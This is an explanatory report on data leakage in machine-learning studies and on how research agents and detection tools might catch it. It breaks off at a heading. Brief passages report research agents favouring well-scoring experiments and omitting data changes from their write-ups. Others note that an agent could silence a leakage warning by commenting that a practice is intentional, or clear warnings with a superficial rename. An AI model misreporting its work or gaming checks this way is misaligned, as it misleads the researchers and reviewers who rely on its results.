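# Can automated research agents detect their own train-test contamination?

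## What leakage is and which kinds have been documented

Machine learning fits a statistical model to past examples so that the model can predict new ones. To measure how well it predicts, researchers hold back some of the examples and compare the model's predictions for them with the known answers. The test is valid only if the held-back examples played no part in building the model. If they did, or if the model had other help it will lack in real use, the score comes out too high. This fault is usually called leakage. It is easy to overlook because the code runs without errors and the result looks like a success. Reviewers have found it in hundreds of scientific papers written by people, and systems built on language models now design, run and write up the same kind of study.

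Suppose a hospital has 10,000 chest X-rays from 4,000 patients and wants a model that flags pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Its researchers divide the images into three parts. They fit models to the training data and use the validation data to choose between them, for example between a small network and a large one. They use the test data only once, to evaluate the chosen model. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) reserves the word "test" for data with no role in development. By that rule, images used to decide when to stop training are development data, even if the researchers call them test data. The pipeline is the whole series of steps from raw images to reported score, including cleaning, choice of inputs, splitting, fitting and evaluation. A research agent is a system built on a language model that plans such experiments, writes and runs the code,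 and reports the results with little or no human help.

Leakage occurs when model development uses information that would not be available for the prediction the study claims to make, which makes the measured score too high. Suppose a hospital's archive holds some X-rays twice under different file names, and one copy lands in the training data and the other in the test data. The model can then score well by remembering the copies it saw in training. This is train-test contamination, the kind of leakage in which test records, or information computed from them, enter training. Leakage can also occur when no test record enters training. For example, doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is visible on later X-rays. A model that has learned to detect collapsed lungs by looking for the tube will do well on the test images but badly on new patients who have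 not yet been diagnosed or treated. The inflation is the reported score minus the clean score, which is the score the same pipeline achieves once the leak is removed.

### The survey and its eight types

The broadest evidence on how common leakage is comes from Kapoor and Narayanan (2023). Their paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers in which researchers had documented errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. Leakage appeared in all 17 fields covered and affected 294 studies. By its May 2024 update, the project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 41 such papers, covering 30 fields and 648 affected studies. Jerdee (2025), in the Princeton senior thesis *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, then used language models to filter five million papers down to a thousand,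 doubled the number of known cases and found signs of thousands more.

It is hard to estimate a rate of leakage from these counts of known cases. Kapoor and Narayanan call their figure a lower bound because each field has its own words for the same mistake, which prevents a systematic search, and because most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. On the other hand, people are more likely to review a field for errors if they already suspect some. The project page lists 156 affected papers out of 171 in a review of legal prediction and 18 out of 122 in a review of neuroimaging, but neither share is a reliable estimate for science at large. Some of the affected work was prominent. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy, which the press covered before anyone found the leak, and a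 cancer study in *Nature* with over 600 citations.

Kapoor and Narayanan sort the errors into eight types. In terms of the hospital's study they look like this:

- No test set: the researchers score the model on the same images they fitted it to.
- Joint preprocessing: they fill gaps or duplicate rare cases before splitting, so that test images help to shape the training data.
- Joint feature selection: they pick the inputs that best predict the disease in the whole archive, test images included.
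- Duplicates: the same image sits in the training data and in the test data.
- Illegitimate features: an input stands in for the answer, or exists only after the moment of prediction, like the chest drain.
- Temporal leakage: a model meant to forecast next year's cases trains on records from after the test period.
- Dependence between training and test records: different X-rays of one patient fall on both sides of the split.
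- Unrepresentative test set: the test images come from a single hospital, or leave out the borderline cases, while the claim covers everybody.

Earlier writers on leakage did not count the last type, which can occur without any information passing to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it has the same cause as the other types, a correlation that holds in the study's data but not in the population, and the same effect on the score.

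### The civil-war case

A count of affected papers doesn't show whether the errors changed any conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan checked this for civil war prediction, where several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs. The complex models were mostly random forests and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. From 124 papers published between 2016 and 2021, they selected the 12 that predicted civil war, evaluated their models with a train-test split, and shared complete code and data. They reviewed the code of all 12 and found leakage in four. These were the only four of the 12 that claimed an advantage for complex models, and all had appeared in top-ten political science journals.

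The study's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), analyzes the four in its appendix. David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) had tested a random forest on a separate dataset in which over 95% of the values were missing. Of the model's 90 variables, 70 had no value in any row. They filled the gaps with estimates, a routine step called imputation, but they imputed the training and test data together and used the outcome, war or peace, to help estimate the missing values. The procedure therefore filled the gaps in each test row with values that went with that row's outcome in the training data, which left the answer spread over dozens of columns in the test data.

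The leak is visible in one variable, agricultural exports as a share of a country's GDP. In the original records, its values for war and peace overlap heavily. The values imputed for the training data do not overlap at all, and the imputed test values for peaceful years cluster near the imputed training values for peace. A random forest can learn that peace lies within a narrow band. Logistic regression can only let the risk rise or fall steadily with each input, so it benefited much less from the leak. As a result, an error that affected every model made the random forest look superior. Muchlinski's group had already revised its code in response to two published critiques, but the revised code still imputed the training and test data together.

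Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) reused the training file that Muchlinski's group had released, in which missing values had already been filled in, and split it into training and test sets. Aaron Kaufman and colleagues (2019) instead used seventeen input variables that revealed the outcome. Several were other scholars' codings of the same wars, and one, the estimated length of the war, had a value only where a war had broken out. Less obvious were population and GDP, which a war changes in the year it is fought, so the correction used values from earlier years.

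The table compares the best complex model with the best logistic regression, first in Kapoor and Narayanan's rerun of the original analysis and then after correction. The first three rows are in AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen war above a randomly chosen case of peace (random guessing scores 0.5). The last row is in accuracy.

| Study | Error | Original analysis | Corrected |
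|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | training and test data imputed together | 0.95 against 0.83 | 0.64 against 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | reuse of an already imputed file | 0.91 against 0.77 | 0.75 against 0.79 |
| Wang | reuse of an already imputed file | 0.94 against 0.80 | 0.82 against 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | inputs that stand in for the outcome | 0.990 against 0.987 | 0.974 against 0.972 |

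Once the leaks are corrected, very little of the complex models' claimed advantage is left. Wang's lead of 0.14 shrinks to 0.01, and it becomes a deficit, 0.77 against 0.80, when the test years all come after the training years. In the data of Kaufman's group, a rule that predicts war wherever there was war the year before scores 0.975, slightly higher than the boosted trees. These results show that the evidence for the complex models' superiority came from the leaks, but they don't prove that complex models are worse. Wars are rare, so the test sets contain few of them. In another of the 12 papers, the test data held just 11 outbreaks, and the 95% interval around a score of 0.85 ran from 0.66 to 0.95. Gaps of a few hundredths mean nothing with so few outbreaks. The 0.64 for Muchlinski's random forest doesn't measure much either, because the test set consists almost entirely of estimates,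 as the preprint acknowledges.

### Code, data, or facts about the field

According to Kapoor and Narayanan, none of the four errors was visible in the published text, and each kind took different evidence to find. The joint imputation is in Muchlinski's script, where a careful reader can find it without looking at the data. The scripts of Colaresi and Mahmood and of Wang load a file and then split it, which is correct practice. The fault appears only when that file is compared with the older dataset behind it, which has blanks where the released file has values and, in 777 rows, no outcome where the released file has "peace". For the study by Kaufman's group, even comparing the data is not enough. One of its inputs is a column named "sdwars", and a reader needs the codebook to learn that it counts civil wars in progress. Seeing why GDP is a problem as an input also requires knowing how wars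 affect economies.

The evidence for a leak may be in the code, in the data, or only in facts about how the data arose and what the study claims. This distinction matters for research agents because an agent that builds a pipeline has access to the code and the data, but not always to those facts. It has them only if somebody wrote them down where it can read them, or if its language model happened to learn them during training.

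Most of the eight types fit clearly into this scheme. A missing test set, joint preprocessing and joint feature selection are errors in the order of operations and are usually visible in the code. Duplicates can be found in the data. Judging whether a feature is legitimate depends so heavily on domain knowledge that Kapoor and Narayanan chose not to subdivide that type. Their example is a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from the use of drugs that treat it. Temporal leakage and dependence between records can fit more than one category. They are easy to check if the file includes a date or a patient number, but otherwise somebody has to know where the records came from.

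Work on automatic prevention has the same limit. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) presents a programming library that tracks which part of the split each record belongs to, allows any number of evaluations on the validation data, and blocks a second assessment on the test data. Roth states that the library cannot catch a feature that encodes the answer under a different name, or a change, between collection and use, in the process that produced the data.

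Judging whether a study has leakage requires knowing what it claims, because the same code and data can leak under one claim and be sound under another. If the hospital splits its archive image by image, the score is too high as an estimate for new patients but may be fair for follow-up images of existing patients. Baygin and colleagues give an example from brain recordings, where 600 segments from 30 people count as only 30 independent cases if the claim is about people who are not in the training data. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), a study of practitioners who develop machine vision for cars, concludes that leakage has no universal definition and that no single tool can therefore detect it everywhere. This is right for leakage across patients, sites and periods, but it goes too far for an error like Muchlinski's, because no one forecasting wars will know the outcome when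 filling in the inputs.

### The agent's work loop

*From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical research agent, which writes code to build medical imaging models at a clinician's request. In each run the agent proposes one code change, trains the model, and scores it on a validation measure fixed at the start. It keeps the change only if the score strictly improves. It discards other changes but records them so that later proposals can take account of failures. After at most 30 runs, the researchers score the final model on test data the agent never saw. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows the same keep-or-discard rule, and must also log its hypothesis and motivation before each experiment. The system in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical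 software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) grows a tree of program versions instead of a single line, so it can return to an earlier version when one branch stops improving.

Leakage can enter at every step of this loop. When proposing a change, the agent may copy a faulty pattern from code it has seen. *SemPipes* (2026) cites pipelines from two agents, AIDE and CatDB, that reproduce leaks common in public code from the competition site Kaggle, though it describes its check as superficial. Leakage can also enter when the agent cleans and splits the data, or when an edit adds a feature that contains the answer. During scoring, an agent that checks its score on the same validation records 30 times, and uses the result to choose each next step, gradually fits its choices to those records. This adaptive reuse makes the validation score too high even if every single run is clean. Finally,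 because an edit that opens a leak raises the score, the rule for keeping changes accepts it like any other improvement, regardless of the agent's intent.

When the agent also writes the paper, problems can arise in the reporting too. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research from hypothesis to manuscript. Neither system used the test data during training. But each had access to test scores when selecting which experiments to report, and favoured experiments that scored well. Both also sometimes used a subsample of the data, or created their own dataset, without mentioning it in the paper.

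Zhao and colleagues had prevented several of these kinds of leakage by keeping the test data away from the agent and splitting by patient wherever the data included patient identifiers. Neither measure stops a model from using chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax, because drains appear in training, validation and test images alike. The public X-ray collection they used also didn't label which images showed a drain. A clinician who knew that drains are usually inserted after the diagnosis raised the problem. The agent then proposed training a separate drain detector on a small labelled dataset and used its output to make the pneumothorax model rely less on drains. On images without drains, AUROC rose in all five test cohorts, including from 0.701 to 0.898 at a hospital in Nagoya. The agent could do the technical work once somebody had named the shortcut, but the experiment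 doesn't show whether it would have thought of drains by itself, since the clinician's warning was part of the request.

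## Leaks that can be found by reading the code

Reading a script can reveal a missing test set, preprocessing fitted on all the data, or the use of test outcomes to choose or encode the inputs. Research agents write their own scripts, so anyone with access to an agent's code can check for these mistakes, and software can automate much of the checking. Finding a leak this way doesn't show how much it raised the score, and some common leaks barely raise it.

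### A pattern found in pure noise

Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues (2022), in *Data Leakage in Notebooks*, demonstrate the problem with 200 rows of 10,000 random numbers, each row randomly assigned to one of two classes. Their script uses all the rows to pick the 25 columns most strongly associated with the class, then splits the rows into training and test data and fits boosted trees. A model can only guess the class from such data, so its accuracy should be about 50%, but the script reports 76%.

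The cause is the number of columns. In 200 rows, a random column typically has a correlation of about 0.07, positive or negative, with a random class. But among 10,000 columns, the best 25 will all have correlations stronger than roughly 0.2 by luck. The script computed these correlations from all 200 rows, including the 50 later used for testing, so a pattern learned from the training rows tends to hold in the test rows too. If the script had split the data first and picked columns using only the 150 training rows, the columns would have looked just as promising in training but been useless in the test. Luck in the final test is unlikely to explain the result, since guessing gets 38 of 50 rows right less than once in a thousand tries.

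Cross-validation does not prevent this leak. It divides the data into, say, five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. If the script picked the columns using all the data before this division, every test part has already influenced the choice.

### A leaking pipeline and its correction

The next example, adapted from the same paper, compares linear regression with ridge regression, a variant that keeps the weights small.

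| Step | Leaking version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load all rows | Load all rows |
| 2 | Find the half of the columns that best predict the outcome, using all rows | Split the rows into training, validation and test data |
| 3 | Split the rows into training and test data | Find the best half of the columns, using training rows only, and keep the same columns everywhere |
| 4 | Fit linear regression on the training rows | Fit linear regression on the training rows |
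| 5 | Fit ridge regression on all rows | Fit ridge regression on the training rows |
| 6 | Score both models on the test rows and keep the better one | Score both models on the validation rows and keep the better one |
| 7 | Report that score | Score the chosen model once on the test rows and report the result |

Step 2 of the leaking version repeats the mistake from the noise example, which Yang's group calls preprocessing leakage. Step 5 trains ridge regression on rows that step 6 uses for scoring. This is overlap leakage, and it can come from a single wrong variable name. Step 6 also uses the test rows to choose between models, which makes them validation data and leaves the study without a test set. Yang's group calls this multi-test leakage.

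### Following the data from source to model

Yang and colleagues built a program that finds all three mistakes by static analysis, which means examining code without running it. It works in four steps:

1. It traces which variable comes from which, through every assignment and function call.
2. It labels the operations along the way. Replacing blanks with a fixed number treats each row separately and carries nothing from one row to another. Taking a mean, fitting a scaler or ranking columns combines rows, so the result contains information about all of them. Oversampling, which adds copies or imitations of rare cases, creates new rows that depend on old ones.
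3. It finds the calls that train or evaluate a model and groups them by model. Code rarely reveals whether a dataset is meant for validation or for testing, because both use the same functions. The program therefore treats data scored repeatedly as validation data and data scored once as test data.
4. It raises an alarm if training data contain a combined result from rows related to the evaluation data, if training and evaluation rows overlap, or if no model has any data that the script scores only once.

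In the leaking pipeline above, the script ranks the columns using all rows, and the training data depend on that ranking. The test rows come from the same source, so the program reports preprocessing leakage. It also reports overlap, because ridge regression trains on the table from which the script took the test rows. Finally, it reports multi-test leakage, because both models are scored on the same rows and there are no others left to test on.

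To measure the program's accuracy, one author hand-labelled 100 randomly chosen notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its output and are the usual format for data analysis. Where the labels and the program disagreed, a second author helped to decide, and the hand label turned out to be wrong in seven notebooks. The program could process 94 of the notebooks. It raised 41 alarms, 40 of them correct (97.6% precision), and found 40 of the 59 real leaks (67.8% recall). The paper also reports an accuracy of 92.9%, but that number is less informative because most notebooks are free of most kinds of leak, so a program that never raised an alarm would have scored 79%.

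The group then ran the program on 107,603 public notebooks, nearly all the usable ones from GitHub repositories created in September 2021. It raised at least one alarm in 29.6% of them: multi-test leakage in 18.5%, preprocessing leakage in 12.3% and overlap in 6.5%. Even among notebooks presented as tutorials, it flagged 16.2%. In two popular Kaggle competitions, over 55% of notebooks had preprocessing leakage, often because competitors had joined the training and test files before cleaning them. Nobody checked these alarms one by one, and some of the multi-test alarms may be false, because a notebook's author may have kept a test set elsewhere.

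These figures describe code that people wrote before research agents existed, but language models learned to program from public code of this kind. Roth argues that a model asked for a classifier will evaluate it on the test set because most of its training examples do. This is plausible, but Roth does not measure it. *SemPipes* gave a few examples of agents copying leaks from Kaggle code but did not report how often this happens.

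*Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models* (2026) audited 1,020 final programs that language models had produced by repeated revision, using static detectors and a manual review of every alarm. Of the 24 flagged programs, 22 had broken a rule of the study, but most of the rules concerned permitted designs, such as the number of models in an ensemble. Only four programs had refitted their preprocessing during prediction, which lets the records being predicted influence their own preparation. Four in a thousand is far below the rate in public notebooks, but the two rates are hard to compare because the models had been instructed to avoid such practices, and the paper describes its audit as targeted, not as proof that other leaks were absent.

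### How much these leaks inflate a score

*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) measured five leaks under the same conditions, using eight datasets (six public and two synthetic), three kinds of model and five random splits. For each leak and each combination of dataset, model and split, Sharma ran a clean pipeline and a leaking one, which gave 600 pairs.

One of the five leaks comes from target encoding. Many models need numbers as inputs, so target encoding replaces a category, such as the name of the referring doctor, with the average outcome of all rows in that category. If the pipeline computes this average before splitting the data, each test row's own outcome becomes part of its input. For a doctor with two patients, each patient's outcome makes up half of the average.

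The table gives the mean inflation in points of AUROC, where one point is 0.01.

| Leak | Mean inflation | 95% interval | Datasets with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all rows | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 8 of 8 |
| Feature selection on all rows | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 7 of 8 |
| Copies of 20% of the test rows in the training data | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 7 of 8 |
| Scaling on all rows | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 4 of 8 |
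| Filling gaps with the median of all rows | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 2 of 8 |

The harmful leaks either use the outcomes of test rows or put those rows into the training data. Scaling and median filling use only the inputs of test rows, and adding a few more rows from the same population hardly changes a column's mean or median.

The inflation varies widely around these averages. Target encoding added 9.79 points on a survey about extramarital affairs and 0.01 on a wine dataset, where the clean score was already almost perfect. In a separate test with logistic regression, the inflation was 5.87 points with about two rows per category and 0.61 with fifty. The inflation also depends on the type of model. Random forests gained the most from duplicates (2.55 points, compared with 0.65 for logistic regression) and the least from leaked feature selection.

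Sharma added a meaningless category with about five rows per value to test target encoding, and 150 to 300 columns of noise to test feature selection. The sizes of these two effects, the largest in the experiment, depend on those choices, and the experiment used only eight datasets. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) found effects of similar size without such additions, comparing leaking and clean procedures on up to 2,047 datasets. Target encoding added 2.1 points on the 1,208 datasets with categories. Feature selection made almost no difference on typical datasets, but added 1.8 points on 49 datasets that had more than one column for every ten rows. Scaling, ordinary encoding and similar steps never added more than half a point.

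Roth also measured the multi-test mistake. Picking the best of ten model configurations by test score gave a result 4.0 points higher than picking one at random. Part of that gain is real, because the top-scoring configuration is often a better model, and more data doesn't remove that part.

Imputation can be harmful. Muchlinski's group used the outcome to fill a nearly empty test file, which inflated the random forest's score by 31 points, whereas Sharma removed only 20% of the values and filled the gaps with medians. Both scripts impute training and test data together, so a detector that checks only for this would flag both in the same way.

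*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) makes a similar comparison on a dataset of telephone customers, where the task is to predict who will cancel. It tests two remedies for the shortage of cancellations, both applied before the train-test split. SMOTE, which creates artificial cancellations by blending similar real ones, inflated the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) by an average of 13.1 points across ten kinds of model. About 36% of the artificial training rows were blends that involved test rows. Class weighting, which counts each real cancellation more heavily and creates no rows, did not inflate the score, even though it was also applied before the split.

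Scaling was among the most common sources of preprocessing leakage in the public notebooks, but when Yang and colleagues reran some of them, correcting the leak often changed the accuracy little or not at all. An alarm for preprocessing leakage is therefore good evidence that the procedure was faulty but weak evidence that the result is wrong. In an agent's work, every such fault should be corrected, since moving a scaler is easy, but the study should be rerun and the scores compared before its conclusion is called false.

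### Detectors for everyday use

Yang's program was a command-line tool for research. *LeakageDetector* (AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues, 2025) turned it into a plug-in for the code editor PyCharm that highlights the leaking lines and offers a "quick fix". *LeakageDetector 2.0* (Truong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended it to notebooks in another editor, VS Code, and added an option to ask a language model for the correction. Neither paper measured detection accuracy. Both rely on the figures from 2022 and add small trials on 31 files, with eight volunteers in the earlier paper and three in the later one.

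The volunteers in the earlier trial mostly liked the quick fixes, though one was less satisfied, and the fixes leave much of the repair undone. For multi-test leakage, the plug-in gives the test data a new variable name at each use and adds a note telling the user to load fresh data. AlOmar and colleagues describe this fix as simply a name change, and it doesn't remove the leak because the rows are the same. Version 2.0 inserts a call to a function for loading new test data, but the user still has to write the function, and the data may not exist. In its printed example, the last line also passes the new data to the model before the column selection, so the model would receive twice as many columns as it expects. A person can finish such a repair, but an agent instructed to clear all warnings could stop at the renaming.

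Other researchers have tried to replace the hand-written rules with a language model. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, labelled 1,904 code fragments from Kaggle, 6% of which leaked. A small model trained on part of these labels reached a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.70. A general GPT model that received only a definition and three examples per class reached 0.19 and 0.52, so about four in five of its alarms were false. That model is now several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting weakness of the design is that the detector receives one fragment at a time. In Yang's notebooks, the operation that caused a preprocessing leak was on average 293 lines away from the training call.

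Samsonau (2026), in *scicode-lint*, divides the work between two kinds of model. Strong models write 66 precise questions about possible bugs in advance, and a small model that runs on a single graphics card answers them for each file. On Yang's hand-labelled notebooks, the results varied greatly by type of leak:

| Leak | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 65% | 100% |
| Multi-test | 80% | 18% |
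| Overlap | none detected | none detected |

The small model missed no preprocessing leakage but raised many false alarms, roughly the reverse of static analysis. The two methods could work in sequence, with the language model flagging suspicious files and the data-flow program confirming them, but only for libraries that the data-flow program supports. Performance was worse on code from published scientific papers. Another language model, rather than a person, judged the 21 alarms in the most serious category, which includes leakage, and upheld only five.

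The question about scaling also has a loophole, because the small model should ignore code whose comments describe the practice as intentional. This exception is meant to avoid false alarms, and it may be reasonable for a human programmer who has thought about the matter. But an agent writes its own comments, so it can prevent a warning about its code by calling the practice intentional.

### A checker inside the agent

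*MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, built at Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST, that enters Kaggle competitions. It finds suitable models on the web, then revises its script one block at a time. Before any version runs, a language model extracts the data preparation code and checks it for leaks. If it finds one, it writes a corrected block, which the system puts back into the script. Because the model works on only one block, the task stays short even when the program is long.

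In the published example, the agent had joined the training and test tables and filled missing ages with the median of the combined data. The corrected code computes its statistics from the training table and applies them to the test table. Judging by Sharma's results, this fix would hardly change the score.

The leak in a second example was much more damaging. In a competition about passengers on a fictional spaceship, the column to predict is named "Transported". Without the checker, the agent built new inputs from that column. As it revised the script, its accuracy on the competition's test data fell from 0.803 to 0.734, but the agent couldn't see this decline from its validation accuracy, which rose from 0.819 to 0.868.

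The measured effect comes from this one competition. Nam and colleagues don't report how many leaks the checker misses or how often it rewrites sound code. The checker also examines only part of the pipeline. If the script prepares its data correctly and then trains on all rows, as in step 5 of the earlier example, the error is outside the block the checker examines. In later systems, a second agent reviews the entire study.

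Programming libraries can also be designed to prevent leaks. In Roth's library, the training function rejects any table that didn't come from the library's own splitting function, so an agent that made this mistake would get an error message immediately. By default, the library also fits scaling and imputation on training rows only. Ordinary libraries already offer a weaker safeguard, pipeline objects that bundle preprocessing with the model, but 18.1% of the notebooks that used them in Yang's collection still had preprocessing leakage, often because some steps were outside the bundle. Roth's library has gaps too. A script can alter columns before the split, or start a new session and split the data again, and an agent that controls its own computer can do either with a line of code. No one has yet tested whether the library reduces errors in practice.

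### What the code doesn't contain

Static analysis requires information about what each function does. Yang and colleagues labelled the functions of five common libraries by hand. Their program can't determine whether a function from elsewhere treats rows separately or combines them, and unsupported libraries caused six of its 19 misses. The same problem arises when an agent writes a custom cleaning function in one file and imports it into another, because these detectors examine one file at a time.

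Leaks are also hard to trace through data saved to disk. Three of the misses came from scripts that stored something in a file and loaded it again. Agents often clean the data in one script and train the model in another, and the second script can show no sign of a leak when read by itself. The two civil-war studies that reused an already imputed file had the same problem.

A detector also doesn't check the split itself. Yang's program assumes that two tables cut from the same source share no rows, so it would accept one table with rows 1 to 100 and another that starts at row 51. It also cannot detect that the source contained the same patient twice, because that requires searching the data.

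Reading the code can also miss repeated testing. If an agent runs 30 scripts and each scores one model once on the same test file, no single script contains multi-test leakage. The evidence is in the agent's log or in a count of how often the test file was opened.

Code contains the names of columns but not their meaning. AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a person's yearly salary from a table that includes the monthly salary. Even if every step is in the right order, the prediction is worthless. A reader who understands the column names will spot this leak, but if the monthly salary column were called "v17", neither a person nor a language model could spot it from the script.

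The checker could close some of these gaps by running the pipeline and recording where each row came from. Yang and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because running takes time and old public notebooks often no longer work. This is less of an obstacle with a research agent, because its pipeline has to run anyway to produce the score.

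## Leaks that show when the pipeline is run on altered data

Running a pipeline can expose leaks that are hard to trace in its code, such as one inside a custom function. The tester alters the data so that the outcome becomes unpredictable, then runs the pipeline again. If the score is still better than guessing, the pipeline has a fault, which the tester can detect without expertise in the data's subject. However, an alteration that removes the real signal often removes the leak too, so the test can miss it.

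### Shuffling the labels

The best-known test reassigns the outcomes at random. The tester gives each X-ray in the hospital's archive the diagnosis of another X-ray, then repeats the analysis with many different shuffles. *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance* (Ojala and Garriga, 2010) describes the standard version, which the programming library scikit-learn provides as the function *permutation_test_score*.

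The function returns a p-value of (C + 1) / (n + 1), where n is the number of shuffled runs and C is how many of them scored at least as high as the run with the real labels. The formula adds one because the real labelling is one of the possible arrangements. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) criticizes published work in genomics for omitting the added one. With n shuffled runs, p cannot fall below 1 / (n + 1), so a p-value of 0.05 takes at least 19 shuffled runs, 0.01 takes 99, and 0.001 takes 999. These minimums are enough only if every shuffled run scores lower than the real one. With 99 shuffled runs, p is still 0.05 if four of them score at least as high as the real one.

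Yang and colleagues' script scored 76% on pure noise because it picked its 25 columns using all 200 rows. Suppose a tester shuffles the labels 99 times and reruns the whole script each time, including the column selection. The shuffled runs also score about 76%, because the original labels were already random. If 50 of them score at least as high as the original, p is 51/100, or 0.51. The leak shows in the average shuffled score, which should be about 50%, and not in the p-value.

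Now suppose the tester shuffles the labels after the script has picked its columns. Those columns fit only the original labels, so the shuffled runs score about 50%, give or take 7 points. Probably none reaches 76%, so p is 1/100, or 0.01, and the faulty script appears to have found a real pattern. This mistake is easy to make with scikit-learn because its permutation test function reruns only the model it receives and any preprocessing bundled with that model.

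The test should also repeat the choice between models in every shuffle. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 40 people with no real effect and eight candidate pipelines per study. When shuffling began only after the best pipeline was chosen, 24% of the studies gave results that were significant at the 5% level. Repeating the choice within every shuffle reduced this to 4%. Both figures are rough because each comes from at most 30 simulated studies.

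The average of the shuffled scores is more useful than the p-value for finding leaks, and it takes fewer reruns. In scikit-learn's example, the shuffled accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.057. The average of ten runs therefore has a standard error of 0.018, which is precise enough to tell 0.60 from 0.50.

A leak raises scores on the shuffled data if it gives the model the shuffled outcomes of test rows. The table applies this rule to the common leaks, assuming that the tester shuffles the outcomes row by row before the pipeline starts.

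| Leak | Shuffled scores | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Feature selection or target encoding on all rows | above chance | the inputs reflect the shuffled outcomes of test rows |
| Training on the test rows by mistake | above chance | the model memorizes their shuffled outcomes |
| Choosing the best of many models by test score | above chance | the luckiest model wins |
| Copies of one record in training and test data | at chance | the copies get unrelated labels |
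| Illegitimate feature | at chance | the shuffle breaks its link to the outcome |
| Training on records from after the test period | at chance | the shuffle erases trends over time |
| Scaling on all rows | at chance | the step doesn't use outcomes |

Missing the scaling error matters little because it barely changes the score, but missing illegitimate features is serious. In the paper on *bioLeak*, a software package for leakage checks, Korkmaz (2026) compared two pipelines that predicted three-year survival from 2,015 ovarian cancer samples. One was clean, and the other had a looser split and three leaking inputs, including the outcome itself with random noise added. The clean pipeline scored an AUROC of 0.61 and the leaking one 0.81, but in the shuffle test both had shuffled scores around 0.5 and a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

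Shuffling labels by person exposes leakage from repeated records of the same person. In *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017) simulated 20 people with 10 to 20 records each and inputs unrelated to the disease. With records split at random, the model reached an AUROC of 0.80. When they shuffled the diagnoses by person, so that all of a person's records got the same new label, the median AUROC was still 0.77. The model was recognizing people, so it could learn any label attached to them. Shuffling record by record would have hidden this by giving one person's records conflicting labels. With the original diagnoses and each person's records kept on one side of the split, the AUROC dropped to 0.57.

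*PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who don't program, suggests checking scores that look too high with a weaker variant, which shuffles only the training labels and retrains the model. This variant misses most leaks because a model trained on random labels will, on average, do no better than chance against the true test labels, even if one of its inputs is a copy of the answer.

### Noise and planted columns

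A tester can also keep the labels and replace every input with random numbers. Like label shuffling, this exposes faulty feature selection. It also exposes some leaks outside the input table. For example, the score stays high if an archive lists all its pneumothorax cases first and the pipeline uses the row number. The noise table needs as many columns as the real one, because with more columns, more will match the labels by chance. With 10,000 noise columns and 60 random labels, Baygin and colleagues report an accuracy of 93.3% when the pipeline selects columns on all rows, and 51.7% when it repeats the selection within each training set. The test can't detect an illegitimate feature, because it overwrites that feature too.

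A tester can also add a useless column without changing the real data. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have the disease, and the added column assigns the patients at random to 200 groups of five. If the pipeline applies target encoding to this column before the split, each patient's own outcome makes up a fifth of their group's average. The encoded value is then 0.2 higher, on average, for sick patients than for healthy ones, and the column by itself has an AUROC of about 0.75. If the pipeline computes the averages from training rows only, the column has an AUROC of 0.5 on the test data.

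A planted column can also reveal whether a patient's records are in both the training and test sets. The tester gives each patient a random number and repeats it in all of that patient's records, so the number can help only if the model saw that patient in training. In another simulation by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, each person's records shared a random level unrelated to the disease, and a record-by-record split still produced an AUROC of 0.89.

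Planting a column takes only one or two extra training runs. But it detects only faults in how the pipeline treats columns and splits rows, and it can't show whether a real column contains the answer.

### Telling training rows from test rows

Another test, adversarial validation, checks whether the training and test data look alike. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes the procedure, in which the tester marks each row as training or test, mixes the rows, and trains a classifier to predict the mark. An AUROC near 0.5 means the two sets are hard to tell apart. *Adversarial Validation Approach to Concept Drift Problem in User Targeting Automation Systems* (2020) reports its use at Uber, where the data changed over time. *Lightweight Boosting Models for User Response Prediction Using Adversarial Validation* (2023) describes training one classifier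 per column to find the columns that differ.

This test can mislead about contamination. If the hospital splits its X-rays at random, the training and test sets look alike whether or not they share patients, and duplicates make them look even more alike, so a score of 0.5 is not evidence that the split is clean. A high score can also be harmless, because a model tested on next year's patients should face somewhat different data. The test is better at finding an unrepresentative test set, such as one from a single hospital, or a column that the pipeline computes differently for training and test rows.

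*Déjà Vu* (2018) instead tests whether a finished image classifier was trained on part of its validation data. If it was, the model should behave differently on the validation set than on an untouched test set, so the method compares the two. It detected the leak when the training data included 10 validation images per class, but not when it included five or fewer.

### Removing the strongest feature

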